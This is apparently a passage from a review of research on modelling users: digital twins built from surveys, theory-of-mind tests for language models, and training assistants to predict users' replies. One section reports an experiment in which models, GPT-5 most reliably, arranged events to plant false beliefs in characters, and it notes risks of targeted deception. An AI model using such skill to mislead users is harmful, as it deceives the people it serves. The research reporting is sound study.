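$$y_{ij} = m_j + d_{ij},$$

where $m_j$ is the typical answer to that question and $d_{ij}$ is how far this person departs from it. A within-person correlation takes one person and compares predicted and real answers over many questions. A twin can score well on it by knowing only $m_j$, for instance that nearly everyone values honesty more than filling in forms. An across-person correlation takes one question and compares predicted and real answers over many people. Since $m_j$ is then the same for everyone, only the $d_{ij}$ can help.

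Suppose four users rate, from 1 to 5, how much they want each of four things in an assistant's replies. A predictor that knows nothing about them gives everyone the most common rating for each:

| User | Correct facts | Worked examples | Blunt criticism | Repeated warnings | Accuracy | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
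| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| *Guess for everyone* | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | | |

Accuracy with partial credit averages 0.89, and the within-person correlation averages 0.90. Yet the predictor doesn't distinguish between these people. It predicts 3 for both Ben, who hates blunt criticism, and Dev, who loves it. Because the predictions in each column are identical, the across-person correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

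The reverse can also happen. In an illustration from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, so the two kinds of twin are equally accurate, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

Park and colleagues' revision reports both kinds of correlation for the Opus 5.5 interview twins:

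| Measure | Within-person | Across-person |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, twin | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits, person two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Economic games, twin | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games, person two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, the gap is even wider for the demographic twins, at 0.56 within people and 0.04 across them. They predicted which games draw larger sums, but not which people are generous.

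Accuracy and correlation can differ just as much on a single question. On a GSS question about whether a police officer may hit someone who was verbally abusive, the GPT-4o interview twins were right 94% of the time, but the across-person correlation was −0.01. Presumably almost everyone gives the same answer, and the twins couldn't pick out the exceptions. On how often people pray, the twins chose the exact option only half the time, but the correlation was 0.75.

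In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with six other models and found the same pattern. Overall accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and within-person correlations were medium to large. Most across-person correlations were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, though. On GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' interview-and-survey twins had an across-person correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.76 when people answered again two weeks later. Their statistic estimates the correlation between the opinions behind the answer options and tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.197. The questions probably matter too. A two-hour conversation about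 someone's life, plus their other survey answers, is good evidence of their views on religion or abortion, while a personality questionnaire is much weaker evidence of whether they would share a particular article.

### Which records help

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that a record helps most when it is closely related to the question. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for decades and wasn't designed for making twins. On 183 held-out questions, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best across-person correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. The held-out questions came from the panel itself, so the rest of the record probably covered related topics, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies on unrelated topics.

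More information helped Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins, but with diminishing returns. The researchers ranked the panel's questions by how much people's answers varied, and the top 75% provided most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% from demographics.

Giving a model only the relevant parts of a person's record can even work better than giving it the whole record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) predicted whether Twin-2K-500 participants would buy certain products at a stated price. The program had a model propose traits that might affect the purchases, looked for evidence of each trait in people's survey answers, and kept a trait only if that evidence improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept two traits,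 restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, which together drew on seven survey answers. The program also wrote a rule for when each trait should count.

Deng and colleagues then tested this short summary on 30 other people and 20 other products. GPT-5.4 nano was 62.3% accurate with the summary, compared with 57.3% with the full survey record. When they scored the same predictions against people's repeated answers, accuracy was 62.6% with the summary and 55.8% with the full record. Larger models with the full record did no better than GPT-5.4 nano with the summary. Even so, these were yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing gets 50%, and people repeated their own answers 85% of the time.

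A summary written without a particular question in mind doesn't have this advantage. Kinzinger and Hartmann got more accurate answers from the raw record than from a written description of the person, at least when they used all the available questions. In Park and colleagues' study, bullet-point summaries of the interviews did almost as well as the transcripts (68.7% against 69.4%), which suggests that the twins' accuracy came from what people said and hardly at all from how they phrased it.

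### A user known only from chats

An assistant may have past conversations about recipes, code and holidays, in which the user revealed things about themselves only in passing, but it seldom has an interview or a survey. The closest test so far used Facebook posts, which people also wrote for other purposes. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of posts. Giving the models the posts didn't consistently make their answers more accurate. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, predictions often stayed near the middle of the scale, and longer collections of posts didn't reliably reduce the error.

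Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then answered the questionnaire fairly consistently with those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. The newer models in Park and colleagues' study might infer more from the same posts, but that study gave them interviews instead, which asked people directly about their lives.

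However, most assistants only need to predict how a user will react to a particular reply, which doesn't require a personality profile. For some questions, the user's past chats are better evidence than any survey. A user who has asked three times for shorter answers has in effect said they would dislike a long one. But the same chats may contain no evidence of whether that user wants to hear that their business plan is bad. Without that evidence, the assistant will tend to predict the average user's reaction, or a stereotype based on the user's age or job, and the prediction may still sound personal.

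A developer can check for this by running each prediction with the user's record, with no record, and with somebody else's. If all three are equally accurate, the assistant is predicting people in general. General predictions can be enough to choose between drafts when users mostly agree, as they do about repeated warnings in the invented table. But the assistant can't use them to work out that it should be gentle with Ben and blunt with Dev.

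## Theory-of-mind tests, from stories to live conversation

A digital twin predicts a person's answers from lasting facts about them, such as their opinions and habits. But a user's next reaction also depends on what they believe at the moment, which may be wrong. Suppose a user writes "Please summarize the report I attached" when the upload has failed. To reply sensibly, an assistant has to work out that the user thinks the report has arrived. Psychologists have tested this kind of reasoning in children since the 1980s with stories about characters who hold false beliefs, and researchers now give similar stories to language models.

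### Sally and Anne

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) retell the best-known of these stories in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally expect to find it when she comes back? The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble.

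If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a reader could say where Sally thinks it is by reporting where it actually is, without considering Sally at all. Because Anne moves the marble, that approach gives the wrong answer, so psychologists usually take a correct answer as evidence of theory of mind. The evidence is weaker for a language model, because its training data contain many copies and variations of the story. It may have learned that in such stories the answer is the first location.

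Michal Kosinski tried to rule out memorization by using 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In the results he published in 2024, GPT-4 did best of the 11 models he tested and solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025).

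Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the earlier version by making small changes to the stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag that contains popcorn but has a label reading "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly expected Sam to believe that the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman then removed Sam's reason for believing this, in four different ways, and GPT-3.5 still gave the old answer a very high probability:

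| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*). But four wrong answers at such high probabilities are hard to explain if the model was following what Sam could see and read.

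In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a range of tests to three models and a total of 1,907 people, a comparison that both sides had lacked. People and models made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. On altered stories like Ullman's, the GPT models did badly, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks theory of mind. People may also follow the familiar script, or overlook that a transparent bag shows its contents.

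Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on every theory-of-mind test they used except one about social blunders. In a typical item, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that it couldn't tell from the story, though the expected answer was no. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it could make the inference but wouldn't commit to it. An assistant with this habit could suspect that a user has misunderstood something and never act on it.

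### How a model finds the answer

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should rule out simpler explanations one by one, as they do when studying animals. Sahin and colleagues did something similar by looking inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on pairs of closely matched stories, copied a single head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer shifted.

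They found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in the middle layers, signals that somebody's belief no longer matches the world. The other, in later layers, uses this signal to look up either the old location or the new one. The first group also signals a mismatch when no belief is involved, as with a photograph taken before an object moved or a list that a Python program copied before changing the original. Across all heads, the effects in belief stories and in code correlated at 0.87.

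Sahin and colleagues also extracted the signal from photograph stories and added it to the model while it read belief stories. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. On code, the signals from belief and photograph stories had under 40% of the effect of code's own signal. The researchers leave open the possibility that the model also has some mechanisms specific to beliefs.

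A correct answer about Sally shows that a model can keep an outdated record apart from the current facts. That helps real users, such as the one with the failed upload, even if the assistant handles their belief like a photograph. But unlike photographs, users also jump to conclusions, forget what they saw and take offence. Even with simple characters, a model can lose track when the story gets complicated. Sahin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program searched for hard combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. GPT-4o answered correctly 9% of the time on those stories.

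### Bringing a belief about

An assistant could answer every question about its user's beliefs correctly and still treat the user badly. For example, it might invent a summary of a missing report, then correctly say that the user thinks the report is attached. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap using a distinction from earlier research. Literal theory of mind is the ability to track or predict what someone thinks and does, while functional theory of mind is the ability to turn those inferences into sensible decisions.

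*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests the functional kind by reversing the Sally-Anne story. The player receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with and has to arrange events to produce them. The player can send characters to different rooms, move objects or put them in containers, and change settings such as a laptop's charge, but can't persuade anyone by talking. Characters always go where the player sends them and believe only what they have seen.

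For example, the goal may be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The player moves Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then takes the laptop to reception. Swapping the last two steps would fail, because Olivia would see the laptop leave. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person think that another is mistaken, and some tasks combine two or three goals.

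The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each in five places, which gave 600 tasks, 440 of them with at least one false belief. Six models attempted all the tasks. Forty people did 15 each, so every task had one human attempt. They first had to pass two practice tasks, and they worked with pictures they could drag around because a text version had gone unexpectedly badly in a pilot.

Each task also had a question version for the models. It told a story in which the goal came about and asked about every belief and location involved, and a model passed only if all its answers were right. Slater and colleagues give the true-belief results as variances and differences between players, from which the rates in the last column follow:

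| Player | Questions, false beliefs (%) | Acting, false beliefs (%) | Acting, true beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| People | – | 54.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 |

GPT-5 succeeded on about 82% of all tasks, compared with 64% for people. Its lead came entirely from tasks that involved producing false beliefs, since people did marginally better at producing true ones. The comparison is somewhat loose, because people and models used different interfaces, and the people were paid volunteers with little reason to try hard.

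Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on the questions but was less than half as successful as GPT-5 at acting. It passed the question version of 370 false-belief tasks but the action version of only 148. The action version also tests planning, because a plan has to satisfy every goal at once, whereas a model can answer questions one at a time. Only part of the drop is therefore a failure to use what it knew about beliefs.

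GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but often on different tasks. In 74 cases it produced the right beliefs after failing the questions, and in 62 cases the reverse happened. Failing the questions raised its risk of failing the action only from 20% to 27%. So even when a model's averages are similar, its answers to the questions are a poor guide to which situations it will handle badly.

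The five places were a hotel, a wedding reception, a hospital, a military base and a government building. GPT-5's overall success rate had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across them, compared with about 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues think this may be because GPT-5 relies more on word associations than people do. With 120 tasks per place, however, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points for GPT-5, and the human figure is surprisingly low, so chance may exaggerate the difference.

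### Is the gap between true and false beliefs good news?

Every model, like the human participants, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones.

Another explanation is that the true-belief tasks are easy. To create a false belief, the player has to control what a character misses as well as what she sees. A true belief will often form by itself if everyone is in the room when things happen. The two Haiku models, both from 2024, almost never produced a false belief but produced true ones about as often as GPT-5 did, which supports this explanation. Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief tasks still require theory of mind, since characters have to witness the right events, but the tasks can't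 require much of it if the weakest models do so well.

If the gap mainly reflects missing ability, it should shrink in more capable models. It was about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8 points for GPT-5, the best player. People had a gap of 35 points, even though they can deceive each other.

The experiment also can't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the researchers assigned every goal without giving a reason. It does show that GPT-5 could produce false beliefs on request far more reliably than the older models. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, says the risks of improving this ability include more targeted deception, extraction of private information and encouragement of unwarranted trust.

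### Knowing what the other side doesn't know

The characters in Slater and colleagues' rooms have beliefs but make no decisions. Rocca and colleagues tested models with a partner who also has to think. Two copies of a model see the same four words and win if they pick the same one without communicating. Each has a profession. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and the best choice depends on what they know about each other:

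| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own profession, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither | bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When one player had more information, most of the other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games, usually because that player didn't account for how little information the other had. When neither player had any information about the other, nearly all the models failed unless prompted to reason about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt.

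An assistant can easily make the mistake in the second condition with a user, for instance by explaining a problem in terms the user has never come across. Rocca and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found many failures of functional but not literal theory of mind, in which a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word.

The third condition is less convincing. A tailor who knows nothing about the other player sees two words unrelated to tailoring, "scalpel" and "bicycle", and has no obvious way to tell which one the other player will find neutral. Without human results, we don't know whether people would choose "bicycle" either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios, which may have given it an advantage over models with different word associations. Since each model played against a copy of itself, a player could sometimes succeed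 just by assuming that the other thought the same way, which an assistant can't assume about its users.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models against opponents that don't think like them. In one game, the model or person plays an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and a computer plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, the employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game, and it did better than people in rock-paper-scissors against increasingly sophisticated opponents.

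Three other models earned much more in the first game when the prompt made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 points per round to 27.8, level with people, and its predictions were better than chance. The other two models improved without predicting well. DeepSeek rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions worse than chance. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped these two models partly by making them less repetitive.

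### Do better scores make a better assistant?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether methods that raise models' scores on story tests also help in conversation. They chose four methods. A foresight prompt tells the assistant to anticipate the user's needs and follow-up questions before it answers. A perspective prompt tells it to estimate what the user knows, wants and hasn't understood. The other two train the model on false-belief stories, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues rewrote the stories so that one of the characters narrates, which makes them more like a conversation.

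They applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. Most of the improvements on story tests were small. On a test with nested beliefs, GPT-4o rose from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama from 34% to 38–39%. On a simpler test, the perspective prompt slightly lowered both models' scores, but reinforcement learning raised Llama's from 61% to 81%. This version of Llama is therefore the most informative about whether gains on story tests carry over to conversation, since the smaller gains could not be expected to change a conversation much.

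The researchers then tried the models in nine kinds of simulated conversation. Five involved questions with a correct answer, covering mathematics at three levels, physics, and moral reasoning. None of the methods reliably helped. GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 83.2% changed by at most 0.6 points, and all four versions of Llama did slightly worse than the original. With reinforcement learning, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.8%. The only statistically significant change in any subject was a 6.6-point drop in physics for Llama after fine-tuning, and among 35 such comparisons one is likely to look significant by chance. GPT-4o improved by 3 to 4 points in moral reasoning, where one might expect understanding people to matter most, but these gains could also be due to chance.

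Two more kinds of conversation, with 100 tasks each, involved writing code and editing documents. Again, no method produced a significant improvement. Nearly every version did worse than its original at coding, and every version of Llama did worse at editing. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

One simulated conversation suggests why. A user wrote only "I took photos at an art gallery." The original model offered to help with any questions, while the models with the two prompts guessed what the user might want to know and answered that. When a task has one correct answer, such guesses are useful only if they are right, so asking the user would often be safer.

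The other two kinds of conversation were counselling and emotional support. Results there were better for GPT-4o but mixed for Llama. The table shows how each method changed the overall rating and the rating for ethical conduct. The original models' overall ratings were between 7.36 and 7.45.

| Model and method | Counselling, overall | Counselling, ethics | Support, overall | Support, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
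| GPT-4o, foresight prompt | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, perspective prompt | +0.21 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Llama, foresight prompt | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Llama, perspective prompt | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | −0.01 | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | +0.01 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.40 |

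The largest overall gain, 0.21 points, came from prompts telling the model to pay attention to the user. There was no control prompt that simply told it to answer more carefully, so the gain may have little to do with theory of mind.

Reinforcement learning gave Llama by far the largest known improvement on a story test, but no overall gain in either kind of conversation. Its ratings for listening and empathy rose a little, while those for ethical conduct fell by 0.35 and 0.40. Its safety rating fell by 0.12 in emotional support but didn't fall in counselling. Fine-tuning had similar side effects on Llama. The two prompts caused no significant ethical losses, so the losses probably came from the training itself rather than from any better grasp of other minds. The fine-tuning stories had answers as short as "hotel lobby", and learning to produce such answers may have weakened habits that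 matter when someone is in distress.

### What the participants noticed

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people to talk with the models, 50 for each family. Participants picked a problem they could relate to, such as a breakup, trouble at work or poor sleep, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from all the versions, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

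Participants had no consistent preference. Random rankings of the four versions of GPT-4o would give each an average rank of 2.5, and the actual averages ranged from 2.43 for the perspective prompt to 2.56 for fine-tuning, with the original at 2.53. For the five versions of Llama, random rankings would average 3, and the actual averages ranged from 2.88 to 3.09. The version of Llama with the 20-point gain on stories came first in 11% of rankings, compared with 20% expected by chance. The study was large enough to detect weak agreement between participants, so if the methods improve the experience, people rarely notice.

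Participants' comments were more revealing than their rankings. Some complained that the models "just jump into solutions" and should ask questions first, "like a computer tech would." Others got generic advice they already knew or had tried. Several thought it "overkill" to recommend a crisis line to someone who had only said they were feeling down. Some wanted empathy before any advice, while others found this long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do.

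A story test covers very little of this. The story includes everything the reader needs to work out what Sally believes, but a user with insomnia may not mention having already given up coffee, so an assistant has to notice that it doesn't know this and ask. The disagreement about empathy reflects differences between people, just as some users want blunt criticism and others hate it. General skill at reasoning about beliefs won't reveal which kind of user is typing. Many of the complaints, like those in the ThoughtTrace notes, were about things users tend not to say unless asked.

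A very low score on a false-belief test is a useful warning. The two Haiku models failed over 90% of the false-belief question sets, and they did just as badly when they had to act. High scores are much less informative, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered slightly more question sets correctly than GPT-5 but then produced fewer than half as many of the false beliefs. Judging by Llama, a higher score gained by training on more stories is even less informative. Gong and colleagues compared versions of only two models, both fairly old, so across many models, those with higher scores may also be better with users. To find out, researchers would have to measure test scores and performance with users in the same models, for instance by checking how often each model recommends something the user has already tried.

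## An assistant that predicts the user's reply before answering

Some people who talked with Gong and colleagues' models complained that the assistants offered solutions without asking any questions first. Ordinary training encourages this because it usually scores each reply separately. A clarifying question doesn't solve anything by itself, so it tends to score lower than a confident answer, even one based on a wrong assumption that the user then has to correct. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scored each reply by how the rest of the conversation went.

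### Rewarding a reply for what follows

During training there is no real user to continue the conversation, so a simulator does it. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, such as getting a working program, and talks with the assistant for a few turns after the candidate reply $a$. With $f$ for those future turns, the reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, a)}\big[\,R(h, a, f)\,\big],$$

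the average score $R$ of the whole conversation. This score combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The finished assistant doesn't simulate anything. It has only learned which replies tend to lead to good conversations.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library. The original model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words such as "the", neither of which the user requested. The simulated user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The trained model first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, and its program passes every test.

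The hasty program scores higher than the question when the reward measures immediate helpfulness. If the reward measures immediate success, both replies score zero, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. The question scores far higher once the reward includes simulated turns, especially two or three of them.

In tests with simulated users, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%, and its pass rate on coding tasks from 9.3% to 13.0%. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised them to 12.5% and 11.0%. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original model.

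The trained model sometimes asked too many questions, though. One participant complained of having to repeat information. On a separate test, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### How often users have to correct a model

Logs of real conversations show how much assistants could gain by catching misunderstandings early. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label the turns in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages and rephrased an earlier request in another 5%. In a different dataset, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%.

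The chat models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and in 45% they wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for. The people playing assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes one when users have to make so many corrections.

Corrections also tend to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a message signalled a misunderstanding was 12% initially, but 30% after a message that had signalled one. Some of this is probably because certain requests are hard throughout, so preventing the first misunderstanding wouldn't necessarily prevent the rest. Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster to predict from the opening request alone whether misunderstandings would follow, so that an assistant could ask a question before answering.

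### Ask, draft or commit

Zeng and colleagues make the prediction later, when there is already a draft for the user to object to. Their method, Collaborative Theory of Mind or CToM, works as follows:

1. The assistant writes a short plan, noting what is still uncertain, and chooses to ask, draft or commit.
2. If it asks, the user sees one question and answers it.
3. If it drafts, it writes a complete answer that the user can't see yet. It then opens a user turn and writes the reply it expects.
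4. A fixed set of rules reads this predicted reply. A question mark, or a phrase such as "wrong", "still" or "instead", counts as dissatisfaction. The assistant then writes a new draft with the old one and the predicted complaint in view.
5. Once the predicted reply sounds satisfied, or after three revisions, the user sees the latest draft and replies to it.
6. If the assistant commits, the last draft the user saw becomes the final answer.

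In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a piece of writing with a section on Ultron, a Marvel villain. An ordinary model immediately sends a long draft that misses what the user wanted. The user corrects it twice and reads three long drafts in total. CToM first asks about the tone. It then writes a hidden draft, predicts that the user will find the Ultron section weak, and rewrites it. The user accepts the first draft they see.

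Predicting the user's reply can improve an answer even though the user provides no new information between the hidden draft and the revision. A model may know enough to recognize a weak section without having used that knowledge when writing it. Predicting the complaint puts the problem into words, so the model can address it in the next draft.

### The two training signals

The first signal teaches the assistant to predict replies. Usual fine-tuning sets the loss to zero on the user's words, but here those words are the target. If $d$ is a draft and $u$ is the user's reply to it, with $|u|$ tokens, the loss for that draft is

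$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|u|} \log \pi(u \mid h, d),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant gives to the reply.

The simulated user sees only the drafts that the assistant sends, so after each training conversation the program also shows it the discarded drafts and records how it would have replied. Without these extra replies, the assistant would learn mostly from drafts it had already predicted the user would accept, and would see fewer of the complaints it needs to predict.

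The second signal is a reward for the whole conversation:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,C, \qquad C = 0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\,\ell_u + 0.4\,\ell_a.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures success at the task from 0 to 1. $C$ measures the user's effort, based on the number of user messages $n$ as a share of the maximum $N$, and on the lengths $\ell_u$ and $\ell_a$ of the user's and assistant's visible messages, each as a fraction of a limit. There is no penalty for hidden drafts and no separate reward for accurate predictions.

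Even with a weight of 0.01, effort can matter a great deal because of how the training compares conversations. The assistant attempts each task four times, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation. When all four attempts do equally well, effort alone decides what the assistant learns. Suppose all four succeed, with effort values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The rewards differ by at most 0.003, but after the division the easiest conversation scores +1.16 and the most laborious −1.16. For comparison, a single success among four attempts would score about +1.5.

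### What prediction added

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as the assistant and used the larger Qwen3-32B to simulate the user. The mathematics score is the percentage of problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of tests passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference article.

| Training | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
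| CToM without the prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| CToM without the effort cost | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |

CToM beat plain reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But its lead in coding is only about 2 points, and each coding score has a standard error of about 3 points. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Plain reinforcement learning is a weak comparison for coding and writing because its conversations ended after the first program or draft and never used the user's feedback. The version without the prediction loss is a better comparison because it goes through the same loop. Adding the loss raised the scores by 1.8, 4.1 and 1.1 points. It also reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but barely changed it in mathematics. Removing the effort penalty raised scores further but gave users 15% to 61% more text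 to read.

The loss also helped after the user had seen a faulty answer. When the first program failed at least one test, CToM's average coding score rose to 38.4 one turn later and 46.2 by the end, compared with 33.8 and 40.5 without the loss.

The assistant learned to predict replies only when training targeted them. The table gives two measures of how close its predictions were to the simulated user's replies, both from 0 to 100:

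| Measure and training | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, untrained | 11.9 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Shared words, without the prediction loss | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Shared words, CToM | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |
| Judge's rating, without the prediction loss | 29.9 | 30.4 | 33.0 |
| Judge's rating, CToM | 46.6 | 47.1 | 41.7 |

On the judge's scale, a score of 40 means a weak match and 60 means the prediction has the right general direction but misses key details, so even CToM's predictions were rough. Some of the improvement in shared words probably comes from learning the habits of the simulator, which is instructed to reply "ok" to code that appears correct. Real users are more varied and harder to predict.

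### Why forcing more questions lowered scores

After training, CToM had stopped asking questions in mathematics and almost stopped in coding. Zeng and colleagues checked whether it had given up on questions too early by adding a bonus for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. It then asked more, and scored lower on every task:

| | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without the bonus (% of actions) | 0.0 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
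| Questions with the bonus (% of actions) | 22.1 | 20.6 | 46.1 |
| Score without the bonus | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Score with the bonus | 72.6 | 48.9 | 18.8 |

A mathematics problem already contains everything needed to solve it, and the simulated user won't reveal the answer, so asking a question only uses up one of the four turns. A coding request specifies the function's inputs and leaves only some of its behaviour open. A writing request leaves out most of what the user wants, which is why CToM kept asking questions on writing tasks and lost little when it asked more.

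The bonus also made the assistant commit more often in mathematics, from 2.4% of actions to 9.6%. A mathematics conversation ends as soon as a correct answer appears, so while the assistant can still commit, it can only submit a wrong answer. Some of the 7-point drop may come from these extra commits rather than from questions.

The experiment shows that indiscriminate asking does harm, but training can also reward an assistant for what its questions achieve. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some of the details from image descriptions. They let the assistant ask a simulated user about the missing details and rewarded it for the share it recovered. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped participants match a reference image more closely with fewer questions, an early sign that such gains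 can carry over to real users.

### When to guess and when to ask

When a predicted complaint concerns something only the user knows, CToM's coding instructions tell the model to ask the user instead of revising the draft. But CToM only predicts replies to drafts, so it doesn't predict how useful a question would be.

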